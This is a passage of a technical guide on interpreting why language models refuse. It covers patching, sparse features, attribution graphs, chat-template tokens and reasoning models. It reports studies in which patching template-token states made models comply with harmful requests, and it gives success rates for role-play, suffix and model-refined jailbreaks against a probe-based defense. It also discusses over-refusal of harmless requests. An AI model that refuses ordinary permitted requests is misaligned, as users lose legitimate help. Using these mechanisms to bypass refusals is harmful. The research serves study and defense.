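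### Formats of different length

Copying a hidden state from the fifteenth token of one prompt to the fifteenth token of another makes sense only if both tokens play the same role. Suppose a format adds four options and an instruction to answer with a letter after the process question. The hidden states are identical in both runs up to the end of the question, so patching them changes nothing. The options and the added instruction have no counterpart in the plain prompt, so the analyst can patch only the post-instruction tokens, matching them by counting back from the end. If the format instead adds a system prompt before the question, the states of the question's tokens also differ, and counting back from the end aligns them too.

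Padding works for small differences in length, as in the Llama 2 experiments, which added filler tokens on the left so that the last token of each object had the same position in every prompt. For longer additions, the analyst can put neutral text of equal length into the shorter prompt. The analyst can also add the average difference between the two formats to the hidden states, as Goel and colleagues did in *Risk and Refusal* with the clinicians' instructions.

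The analyst must also decide how many states to copy. Copying the state at a single token may miss an effect that is spread over several. Copying every token's state at one layer is uninformative, because the later layers then receive the same input as in the donor run, and recovery is 1 whichever layer is chosen. Copying the states in one segment is often a good compromise.

Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Question, Then Affirm*, compared these choices in Qwen3.5-VL-27B, an open-weight model with 64 layers. In seven cases, the model refused a prompt when it contained a harmful claim worded as a statement, but not when the claim was worded as a question. The researchers copied states from the question's run into the statement's run at layers 51 to 55:

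| States copied | Refusals that disappeared |
|---|---|
| Punctuation mark only | 0 of 7 |
| Final token only | 4 of 7 (5 of 7 at layer 55) |
| All 22 tokens from the punctuation mark to the end | 7 of 7 |

Although the punctuation mark distinguishes the question from the statement, copying its state alone has no effect this late in the model, because later tokens already contain the information by layer 51. In some cases, the final token alone doesn't contain enough of it to change the answer.

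The result for all 22 tokens is less impressive than it looks. In the paper's main example, the statement and the question differ only in their final punctuation mark. If the same is true of these seven pairs, the states before the mark are identical in both runs, so copying all the states from the mark onward guarantees that the model begins its answer as it would for the question.

### Why an affirmation didn't restore refusal

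Xu and colleagues then added a "Yes" after the question. A question raises a claim without asserting it, and the "Yes" restores the assertion. The researchers had first studied this pattern in image generators, whose internals they could not inspect. Across 108 matched sets, Qwen refused 29.6% of the statements, 8.3% of the questions and 19.4% of the affirmed questions, so the "Yes" brought back about half of the refusals that the question form had removed.

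In 13 sets, the model refused the statement but neither of the other two forms. All its replies to the affirmed questions endorsed the claim, while none of its 12 valid replies to the plain questions did. In these sets, the "Yes" restored the statement's meaning but not the refusal.

To find out why, the researchers subtracted the affirmed question's hidden states from the statement's, over the last 21 tokens at layer 52. Adding this difference to the affirmed question's states brought back the refusal in 12 of the 13 cases. This is a form of activation patching, because it replaces the affirmed question's states with the statement's. The result shows that the refusal depends on something in these states, but it doesn't identify what that is.

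They next divided the difference into a part along the direction in which the question had differed from the statement, and a remainder. Adding only the first part restored refusal in 11 cases, while adding only the remainder restored it in none. After they removed the refusal direction from the first part at the last two tokens, adding it restored refusal in only one case. The affirmed question thus seems to retain some of the change that the question form caused, which keeps its refusal component low.

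Measurements on 105 further samples fit this account. The question form lowered the projection on the refusal direction in 99 of them, and the "Yes" reversed 63% of the drop. A reversal of that size can still leave the projection too low for a refusal. For example, if the statement has a projection of 10, the question has a projection of 0, and the model refuses above 8, the affirmed question ends up at 6.3 and the model still answers.

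The researchers also copied the states of the last two tokens from the statement to the affirmed question at every layer. In the 13 cases, the median recovery of the first token's logit gap was at most 0.03 up to layer 24, 0.40 at layer 37, 0.60 at layer 48 and 0.88 at layer 52. The part of the difference that matters for refusal therefore reaches the final tokens mostly in the second half of the model. A simple classifier could distinguish the three forms at the first layer, so a detectable difference between hidden states doesn't by itself explain a refusal.

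The researchers chose the 13 cases because refusal had not returned in them, so the interventions can't show how common this mechanism is. The study also provides some of the missing evidence on grammatical form, but the forms it compares differ in whether the speaker asserts a claim. The result may therefore not carry over to prompts that make the same request in different forms, such as "How do I kill a process that won't stop?" and "Tell me how to kill a process that won't stop."

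### Estimating many patches at once

In a model with 64 layers, testing every state of a 40-token prompt takes 2,560 patched runs. Attribution patching estimates all their effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the difference between the two states by the gradient of the score in the recipient run:

$$\Delta S \approx (h_{\text{donor}} - h_{\text{recipient}}) \cdot \frac{\partial S}{\partial h}\bigg|_{\text{recipient}}$$

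Suppose a token's state is (0, 1) in the recipient run and (2, 1) in the donor run, and the gradient is (1.5, 0.2). The estimated change is $2 \times 1.5 = 3$, which would raise the logit difference in the earlier example from −1 to 2, a recovery of 0.75. The real patch raised it only to 1, a recovery of 0.5, because the score rose less steeply further from the recipient's state. The estimate can also be too low when the refusal probability is close to 1, which flattens the gradient here as it does for input tokens. The method is therefore best for choosing candidates, which the analyst then tests with real patches.

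### Sparse features

A patched state contains everything the model holds for that token, including the topic, the language and the format. A sparse autoencoder splits it into smaller parts. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands:

$$h = b + \sum_k f_k(h)\, v_k + \epsilon$$

Each direction $v_k$ is a feature, and $f_k(h)$ is its activation, which is zero for most features on any given token. The term $b$ is the same for every state, and $\epsilon$ is the part of $h$ that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

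Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for refusal features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. In each layer, they first selected the ten features whose directions had the highest cosine similarity to the refusal direction. They then ranked these by attribution patching and kept the top 20. The patching score compared "I" with the first token the model produced when they removed the refusal direction. Because the score depended on just two tokens, attribution patching without the first step often picked irrelevant features. Cosine similarity alone worked for Llama but not for Gemma.

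The researchers repeated the selection for seven categories of harmful request. They treated features that appeared in every category as refusal features, and those specific to some categories as harm features. Setting the harm features to negative values reduced the activation of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% for random features. It also lowered the probability of "I" by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama. This suggests that the model first detects a particular kind of harm, and that this detection then activates more general refusal features.

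The evidence for two separate stages is limited because both groups were selected from features that resemble the refusal direction, which would have excluded any harm feature that points elsewhere. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction may not be ideal. The distinction is still useful for comparing two formats of the process question. If "kill" activates the same harm features in both formats but the refusal features activate in only one, the format probably acts between the two stages.

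Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, worked backwards from the refusal direction. They asked which features at layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B would most increase the projection on the refusal direction at layer 15. For each feature, they multiplied its direction by the gradient of this projection and added up the results over the prompt's tokens:

$$g_k = \sum_i v_k \cdot \frac{\partial\big(\hat r \cdot h_n^{(15)}\big)}{\partial h_i^{(5)}}$$

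The researchers applied this method to three harmless prompts that the model answered. For "Develop a strategy for hugging a person", the highest-ranked features were about sexual content, sexual violence and domination. The features that most reduced the projection were about social gestures and farewells. When they added the sexual-content feature to the prompt's hidden states, the model refused and mentioned sexually explicit content. For a question about getting a client to pay for a service, adding a feature for scams made the model refuse to explain how to scam people.

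These results suggest that over-refusal might arise when a harmless word activates features for both a harmful and a harmless reading, and the harmful ones are stronger. But $g_k$ only measures what would happen if a feature became more active. A feature can rank first even if it is inactive on the prompt, so explaining an actual refusal requires multiplying $g_k$ by the feature's activation at each token. Lee and colleagues also suspect that the gradient would be less informative for prompts that the model already refuses. They wrote the three prompts to be close to the border of refusal and chose layer 5 arbitrarily, so their study is only a first test of the method.

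### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces one output token back through a network of features to the words of the prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic researchers built such graphs from a replacement model, in which more interpretable components stand in for the feed-forward blocks. These components are transcoders. They resemble sparse autoencoders, but they learn to imitate what a feed-forward block does to its input. The method also freezes the attention weights at their values for the prompt, which makes the influence of one feature on another linear. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to models that also read images, gives the strength of an edge from source $s$ to target $t$ as

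$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is its effect on the target per unit of activation. A feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2 to its target. Error nodes represent what the transcoders do not reproduce. Researchers remove weak edges, group related features and test the resulting hypothesis by intervening on the original model.

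*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used these graphs to study refusals by Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic production model. One prompt asked for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. The model would advertise either substance alone, so the refusal had to come from the combination. The researchers traced the "I" at the start of the refusal back to the prompt.

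Lindsey and colleagues used connections that hold across prompts to conclude that features for specific dangers activate features for harmful requests in general, which then lead to refusal. The danger features respond mostly to ordinary text, while the harmful-request features typically respond to users' messages in a chat. The chain resembles the one Yeo and colleagues found. Lindsey and colleagues also report that dictionaries trained only on pretraining data contained very few refusal features. Yeo and colleagues' autoencoders came from base models, so they may also have missed some refusal features.

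Another refusal in the study depends more clearly on prompt structure. Without chat formatting, the model completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", although it apparently had no information about him. In chat format, it responded with an apology for not finding a record of him. In the graph, the apology traced back to "can't answer" features. These receive input from features that respond to chat prompts in general, so they seem to be active by default. When the question was about the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppressed the "can't answer" features. Activating the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport.

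So the chat format itself appears to favour this kind of refusal. But the two Batkin prompts differed in more than format, because the chat version was also a question and asked for a one-word answer. Unexpectedly, activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and many interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

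Freezing attention is a particular problem for studying prompt structure, because one part of a prompt can affect another only through attention. In one case, the model began to answer a harmful request and then refused at the start of the next sentence. When the researchers switched off the features that mark a new sentence, the model mostly refused directly if the attention weights were frozen, but kept answering if they could change.

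Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, trace why a head attends to a particular token. They express each attention score as a sum over pairs of features, one at the token that attends and one at the token it attends to. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the heads that selected the letter responded to "correct answer" features on the right option. Moving these features to another option changed the model's answer. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues show in *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings* that the letter a model chooses can also hide its reluctance to answer. When they added a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, the model switched from the correct option to a wrong one.

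Work from 2026 extends these tools. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, also trace why each head attends where it does. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides an open library for training transcoders and building graphs, which should make the method easier to use outside large companies. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) builds graphs that show only the difference in computation between a base model and its fine-tuned version. Its case study traces why a reasoning model writes "Wait" before changing course. The same approach could be used to study refusal, because developers also add refusal in further training.

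### Ablation and redundancy

Ablation tests whether the model still refuses without a particular component. To ablate an attention head, the analyst replaces its output with zeros or with its average over many prompts, then runs the model again. The average is usually safer because later layers may rely on the head's typical output, so setting it to zero can disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to refusal. The logit lens has the same weakness because it effectively sets the output of every later layer to zero.

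Feed-forward layers also affect refusals. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied weights from safety-trained models into matched models without that training. Copying feed-forward weights transferred at least 2.7 times as many refusals of harmful prompts as copying attention weights did.

If an ablation has no effect, the component may still matter, because another one may take over. Suppose that either of two heads is enough to make the model refuse:

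| Head A | Head B | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 3 |
| Ablated | Active | 3 |
| Active | Ablated | 3 |
| Ablated | Ablated | −1 |

If two heads can each do the same job, ablating one at a time would suggest that neither matters. The two redundant safety reminders described earlier pose the same problem, but a backup inside the model can be harder to find because it may stay inactive until the first component fails. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) found that some redundant features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B stayed dormant until the researchers suppressed earlier ones.

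Kamath and colleagues describe a similar effect among attention heads. To change how the model completed a repeated name, they had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of its heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many. They suspect that later heads had been compensating for the altered ones. Freezing the rest of the model measures a component's direct contribution, while leaving it unfrozen measures the net effect after any compensation. Analysts should therefore report which method they used.

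Ablating components in groups can reveal redundancy, but testing every group is impractical. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads and more than half a million pairs of heads. Attribution patching can narrow the list, but it may miss a backup component, because the backup's gradient can be zero while the first component works. One solution is to ablate the strongest candidates and then repeat the search in the altered model. If the model still refuses a prompt after a single head is ablated, this shows only that the head isn't necessary for refusing that prompt.

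## The role of chat template tokens

Suppose a model refuses the process question, and an analyst wants to know whether the model represented it as harmful. The answer can depend on which token's hidden state the analyst reads. At the last request token, refused harmless questions tend to look harmless, but a few template tokens later, they look like harmful requests that the model refused. An analyst who read only the later position might therefore conclude that the model had mistaken the question for a harmful one.

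### Two positions, two groupings

Zhao and colleagues compared the two positions in Llama-2-Chat-7B, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Qwen2-Instruct-7B. At each position and layer, they averaged the hidden states of harmful requests that the model refused, and separately those of harmless requests that it answered. They then took requests where harmfulness and outcome come apart and measured which average each hidden state $h$ was closer to:

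$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmful, refused}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmless, answered}})$$

A positive score means that the state is closer to the refused harmful requests. On average, the results were:

| Request | Last request token | Last post-instruction token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Closer to harmful, refused | Closer to harmless, answered |
| Harmless but refused | Closer to harmless, answered | Closer to harmful, refused |

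The states therefore cluster by harmfulness at the last request token and by refusal at the last post-instruction token. Clustering by refusal appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama 2. The researchers also tested the two tokens before the last request token and all the template tokens after it. Only the last request token showed clustering by harmfulness in all three models.

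The pattern is less reliable for single requests. Used as a classifier, the score at the last request token labelled 78.5% to 100% of the refused harmless questions as harmless, depending on the model. It labelled 93.9% of the answered harmful requests as harmful in Llama 2, but only 59.3% in Llama 3 and 54.6% in Qwen2, which is close to chance. An appendix indicates that the researchers searched for answered harmful requests separately at each position, so the first row of the table may compare different requests. The evidence is therefore stronger for over-refusal, where the model seems to represent a question as harmless but refuses it anyway.

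These results also change how to read earlier work, much of which used the last post-instruction token. A prompt may resemble harmless prompts at that position simply because the model is about to answer it.

### Separating the two directions

Clustering shows that hidden states contain information, but the model might not use it. To test whether it does, Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the last request token and a refusal direction at the last post-instruction token, then added each to the model's hidden states. Adding the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. Because both directions cause refusals, this experiment can't show whether they represent different things.

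The reply-inversion test distinguishes a judgement that the request is harmful from a general push towards refusal. After the request, the researchers added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to which the model should reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A judgement that the request is harmful should therefore produce "Certainly", while a general push towards refusal should produce "No".

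| Request | Normal reply | Steered along harmfulness | Steered along refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, direction added | "No" | Shifts to "Certainly" | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmful, direction subtracted | "Certainly" | Shifts to "No" | Mostly stays "Certainly" |

This is stronger evidence than clustering because the researchers changed the states and the two directions had opposite effects. If the harmfulness direction only triggered refusals, adding it should have made "No" more likely.

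The test is less conclusive about the refusal direction. "No" is a typical refusal word, so this direction could make the model judge a request as more harmful while also making "No" more likely, with the second effect outweighing the first. Asking for neutral labels, such as "A" for harmful and "B" for harmless, would help to rule this out. The researchers also added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the added question, but added the refusal direction to all input tokens, because it had almost no effect on the earlier tokens alone. The comparison therefore varies both the direction and the tokens it is added to.

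A harmfulness direction can also be specific to one kind of harm. For requests involving hate, harassment or violence, subtracting a direction computed from the same category made Qwen2 reply "No" in 100% of cases. Subtracting a direction computed from political campaigning did so in 32%, and subtracting the average direction over all categories did so in 52%. An analyst testing whether "kill" makes the process question look violent should therefore compute the direction from violent requests rather than from a general mixture.

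*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) extends the separation of harmfulness and refusal to reasoning models. In GPT-OSS, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of 0.16. But their relationship varied across the four models studied. Refusal appeared to depend on harm in OLMo and GPT-OSS, although only the OLMo evidence is causal. In a third model, refusal depended on moral content more broadly, and the result for the fourth was unclear.

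### What a missing template shows

Zhao and colleagues first looked at the two positions because removing the post-instruction tokens made refusals of harmful instructions less common:

| Model | With post-instruction tokens | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3-Instruct-8B | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2-Instruct-7B | 98.0% | 81.3% |

Removing these tokens can't change the hidden state of the last request token, which comes before them. Any harmfulness information at that position is still there, so the drop must come from what happens afterwards. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models may not form a refusal signal until they process the template tokens.

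But removing the template also makes the input unfamiliar, and the model may continue the user's text instead of answering it. When the prompt lacked the closing marker, one of Llama 2's replies opened like a magazine article about magic tricks. The researchers counted refusals by searching for common refusal phrases, so they counted any text without one as a non-refusal, even if it was off-topic or incoherent.

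The measured effect of removing the chat template can depend on whether replies that neither refuse nor answer are counted. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model refuses 96 of 100 requests with the template and answers the other 4. Without the template, it refuses 59, answers 16 and gives 25 replies that do neither. The refusal rate falls by 37 points across all replies, but by only 17 points, from 96% to 79% (59 of 75), among replies that either refuse or answer.

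Zhao and colleagues did not test whether removing these tokens also made the models worse at harmless tasks. If it did, part of the drop in refusals could reflect general disruption. An analyst can check this by asking ordinary questions with and without the tokens and by labelling off-topic replies separately.

A drop in refusals is also ambiguous when the template stays intact. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), which studies requests written in an encoded form, points out that an encoding could damage the model's representation of harm or only disrupt how the model uses that representation. The two cases need different remedies, but we can't tell them apart from refusal rates. The researchers tried to settle the question with a probe but withdrew the result because the probe was too unreliable.

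### Where the last token gets its information

In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) kept the template in place and changed only the information its tokens carried. They studied six chat models: Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one that had the same number of tokens.

The researchers first measured how much attention the last prompt token paid to the request and to the template after it. For harmful requests, many heads shifted attention from the request to the template. In one head of Llama-3-8B, for example, the focus moved from the word "tea" in a harmless request to the template word "assistant" in a harmful one. Averaged over all heads, the shifts were:

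| Model | Request | Template after it | Text before the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | −0.050 | +0.045 | +0.005 |
| Llama-2-7B | −0.178 | +0.025 | +0.153 |

Llama 2 is the exception, because almost all the attention that left the request went to the first token. Attention heads often attend to that token when they contribute little, so the shift may mean that these heads became less active.

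Attention weights alone don't show what affects the output, so Leong and colleagues used activation patching. While a model processed a harmful request, they took the vectors that attention heads draw from either the request tokens or the template tokens and replaced them with those from the harmless counterpart. They left the last token unpatched and applied a probe to its final-layer state to estimate whether the model would comply. The probe distinguished harmful from harmless requests with 98.7% accuracy.

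Patching the template vectors in a small number of important heads moved the probe's estimate a long way towards compliance. Patching the request vectors had much less effect, and in most models a large gap remained even as the researchers patched more heads. Patching the template vectors also changed the models' replies. When the researchers did this during generation, the models complied with many harmful requests from a separate test set.

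Patching is better evidence than removing the template because the model still receives a complete prompt. But it doesn't show that the request matters less, or that the template determines anything independently of it. The template tokens are the same in both prompts, so their states can differ only because of the request before them. Patching the request left those states unchanged, so they still held any information they had already received from the request. The experiment shows only that the last token gets most of the relevant information through the template.

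Patching these states can change the model's information about the topic as well as its tendency to refuse. One patched reply from Llama-3-8B opened with "A simple math problem!", although the request had nothing to do with mathematics. Leong and colleagues think the opening came from the harmless request that supplied the patched states.

The two studies also use the word "harmfulness" differently. Leong and colleagues trained probes on template tokens to distinguish harmful from harmless requests and called the result a harmfulness feature. Zhao and colleagues would call much of the signal at the end of the template "refusal". Leong and colleagues' data may not separate harmfulness from refusal, a limitation shared by the data behind the original refusal direction.

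As a remedy, Leong and colleagues propose that safety checks should continue during the answer instead of relying on the template. They applied a probe from a template token to each token of the reply. Whenever its score passed a threshold, they added the probe's direction to the hidden state to trigger a refusal. This reduced the success of three kinds of attack:

| Attack | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B |
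|---|---|---|
| Fixed role-play prompt | 89.3% to 0.0% | 0.0% to 0.0% |
| Generated suffixes | 62.3% to 5.7% | 29.6% to 3.1% |
| Prompts refined by a language model | 94.3% to 11.9% | 56.6% to 16.2% |

The researchers call this a proof of concept, since the model's weights still contain the original shortcut. They also don't report how often the modified models refuse harmless requests. The probe might react to an ordinary sentence about killing a process, which would stop a correct answer halfway through.

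### Why refusal depends on the start of the answer

Earlier work on the first tokens of a response helps explain why the end of the template matters so much. Qi and colleagues found that 96.1% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses to harmful instructions opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and that 96.7% of Gemma's opened with "I am unable". If a refusal has to begin in the first few words, the model must have the information it needs by the end of the prompt.

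To show that safety training mainly changes the first few answer tokens, Qi and colleagues compared the trained model with its base model at each position of a harmful answer. For answer token $k$, they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

$$D_k = \sum_{w} p_{\text{trained}}(w \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{p_{\text{trained}}(w \mid x, y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

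Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the answer so far and $w$ runs over the vocabulary. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens. If the trained model gives the first a probability of 0.95 and the base model gives it 0.05, the divergence is about 2.65. If the probabilities are instead 0.6 and 0.5, the divergence is about 0.02.

Qi and colleagues attribute the concentration of safety training's effect on the first few tokens to the training data. People rarely write example answers that start to fulfil a harmful request and then refuse. In later training, the model is scored on its own answers, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that it could learn to recover from. When they trained a model on examples that do switch from a harmful opening to a refusal, its safety training affected later tokens too. How much refusal depends on the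 end of the template may therefore vary with the model's training.

Even a standard refusal can develop over several answer tokens. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) applied the logit lens to 17 refusals. In the examples shown in detail, "sorry" was the third token and a word such as "cannot" was the seventh. In all 17 cases, "sorry" first became the top prediction at layer 22 or 23. According to the paper, this shows when particular words become the leading prediction, which is not necessarily when the refusal is determined.

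### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought between the prompt and the answer, so the last prompt token no longer comes directly before a refusal. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested whether the outcome is already fixed at that point. For each of 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts, they generated five chains of thought and then five answers from each chain. A model judge scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. If the prompt alone determined the outcome, the scores should vary as much within a chain of thought as across all of them. The average standard deviations were:

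| Model | Across all answers to a prompt | Within one chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

These averages overstate the effect of the reasoning, because some of the reduction in standard deviation would occur by chance. Suppose a prompt gets 25 answers, five from each of five chains of thought, and all refuse except one that complies at random. The standard deviation across all 25 answers is 0.20. Within chains, it is 0.40 for the chain that contains the compliant answer and zero for the other four, which averages to 0.08. Randomly reassigning the answers to chains would show how large a reduction to expect by chance.

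The prompts where the reasoning clearly made the difference are more convincing. On these prompts, some chains of thought almost always led to refusal and others almost always led to compliance. Yamaguchi and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each sentence and let the model continue ten times. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence often settled the outcome. Two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite outcomes in almost all of 15 continuations. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settled more gradually.

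For such prompts, the hidden state at the last prompt token is identical in every run, so it can't determine whether a particular answer will be a refusal. At most, it can predict how often the model will refuse. A format might also leave this state almost unchanged but make a different first sentence more likely, which then leads to a refusal. The timing may vary between models. The study covers only four and compares the timing in two, which differ in both size and training.

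### Choosing and reporting a position

An analyst should choose the position before looking at the results, based on the question:

| Question | Position to read |
|---|---|
| Does the model represent the request as harmful? | Last request token |
| Is a model that answers directly about to refuse? | Last post-instruction token |
| When does a reasoning model settle on refusal? | Last prompt token, after each sentence of reasoning, and just before the final answer |

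The first row is ambiguous for prompts with added text, because "end of the instruction" could mean the end of the question or the end of the user's turn. Reports should therefore identify the exact token. If options and a letter instruction follow the process question, they can't affect the state of the question's last token, so the analyst also has to read a later token, such as the last one in the user's turn.

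In a test of Gemma-2-2B with one pair of prompts, Leong and colleagues found that a closing quotation mark had causal effects similar to those of template tokens. The process question ends with a question mark, which might act the same way, so the result is also worth checking at the word before the mark.

The choice of layer also matters. In the multilingual model studied in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), information about harm was available in the middle layers, but most of the change that accompanied refusal came later. That change had a length of 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18, and its cosine similarity with the harm direction never exceeded 0.10. A reading at layer 11 could therefore miss most of the refusal signal.

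An analyst should report the exact token, layer and template, and explain how they were chosen. The analyst should also report where they computed and applied the direction, and the result for at least one other position. For the process question, the analyst could write, "We computed the refusal direction at the final line break of the Llama 3 template, from refused and answered harmless questions, and measured it at the same token in both formats. We chose layer 14 on separate prompts. The result was similar at the 'assistant' token."

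## Testing whether an explanation is right

A convincing explanation of a refusal can still be wrong, and each kind of error needs its own test. An attribution may highlight "kill" in the process question even though the model would have refused without that word. A probe may succeed by detecting the letter format rather than the coming refusal.

### Highlighted text that doesn't matter

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) splits faithfulness into two conditions. An attribution's scores must predict how changing the input affects the model's output, and the changed inputs must resemble the model's training data. Deleting words tests the first condition but often violates the second.

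A deletion test removes parts of the prompt from highest to lowest attribution score and records the refusal score after each step. If the ranking is right, the refusal score falls early. An insertion test starts from an empty or neutral prompt and adds the parts in the same order, so the refusal score should rise early. Both tests depend only on the order of the parts. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* attributes its own method's weaker insertion results to this dependence on order, because the method spreads attribution over many words and a little noise can swap their order.

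A fall in the score means little by itself, because removing almost any text changes a model's output. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, therefore compare the highlighted tokens with random sets of the same size. They keep only the chosen tokens and calculate how much of the original score $s$ remains:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(\text{kept tokens}) - s(\text{empty input})}{s(\text{full input}) - s(\text{empty input})}$$

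In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being a positive review. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the probability is 0.72, and with no text it is 0.50. The retention is therefore $(0.72-0.50)/(0.78-0.50) \approx 0.79$. If this beats the retention of 46 out of 50 random word sets, the win rate is 92%, which they call strong evidence of faithfulness. But their own formula gives a p-value of $(1+4)/(50+1) \approx 0.10$, so a single prompt isn't enough to establish faithfulness. The phrase also has only ten possible word pairs, so many of the 50 draws would be repeats.

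If a prompt has four structural segments, a random choice finds the most influential one a quarter of the time. One correct pick is therefore weak evidence that an attribution method works, and the analyst has to combine results from many prompts. Suppose a gradient attribution picks the segment whose removal changes refusal most in 20 of 40 such prompts. Random choice would get about 10 right, and the probability of it getting at least 20 right is below 0.1%.

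Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradient attributions in seven models on four English text-classification tasks. When they kept only the highlighted tokens, those tokens did worse than random sets in 18 of 56 cases. Some of these results were only just below 50%, but most involved gradients, which often gave the highest scores to function words at the start of the text.

The way of removing text also changed the results. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the tokens selected by attention in a Llama 3.2 model beat random sets 86.4% of the time when the researchers deleted the other tokens, but only 42.6% of the time when they replaced them with words from unrelated examples. Switching between deletion and replacement changed the verdict in five of 28 such comparisons for attention. An analyst should therefore use both methods and treat a disagreement between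 them as uncertainty about the attribution. None of the tasks involved refusal, so it is unknown how much the methods would disagree there.

People's judgement of which words matter cannot replace this test. Basu and Chakraborty found no correlation between an attribution's win rate and its overlap with the words that human annotators marked as important. With about 400 examples per model, they could have missed a weak correlation, but a strong one is unlikely. This result supports the earlier caution about the XSB comparison.

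The same approach works for longer pieces of text. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) deletes whole sentences, which suits prompts with several instructions. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) does this using only the model's text output and also compares the selected sentences with random ones. It notes that a model can reproduce plausible text from memory after the relevant sentences are deleted. Similarly, a model that refuses almost everything would keep refusing whichever part the analyst removed, so the test needs prompts whose refusal score can change.

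### Attributions that ignore the model

An attribution should also stay similar when the prompt is paraphrased. Suppose a method attributes most of the refusal to "kill" in "How do I kill a process that won't stop?" but almost none in "What's the best way to kill a process that won't stop?" If the model refuses both prompts equally often, at least one of the attributions is doubtful. If it refuses them at different rates, it may really be reacting to different words. The analyst should therefore compare the refusal scores before reporting how much each part's attribution varies across several paraphrases.

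A stable attribution method can still fail to explain the model. For example, a method that always highlights the rarest word would be perfectly stable. A randomised-model check can expose such a method. The analyst replaces the model's weights with random values, one layer at a time or cumulatively, and repeats the attribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that if the attribution barely changes, it can't be explaining the model. Guided backpropagation and deconvolution, two methods developed for images, failed this check. According to *Back to the Baseline*, such methods depend only on the input image.

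Another version of the check trains the model on randomly permuted labels. This is impractical for a large chat model but feasible for small classifiers like the ones Pu and colleagues trained to predict refusals. For a chat model, the analyst can instead compare its attributions with those from its base model, which has had no refusal training. If "kill" gets the same credit for the opening "I can't" in both models, the attribution probably reflects little of what refusal training added. A method must pass these checks, but it can pass them and still assign credit wrongly.

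### Probes that fit noise

An analyst can measure how much a probe overfits by shuffling the labels and repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compares the best of 29 layers with the best of four baselines, which favours the probe slightly even when the hidden states contain no signal. The probe beat the baselines by around 1 percentage point with shuffled labels, so a margin of that size with the real labels is not evidence of a signal.

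Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) also used shuffled labels in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They studied how models refuse when they lack the knowledge to answer and when they decline for safety reasons. A probe for refusal in general had an AUROC about 0.45 above its shuffled version. A probe that separated the two kinds of refusal was only about 0.11 above its shuffled version, so the signal shared by both kinds was much easier to detect.

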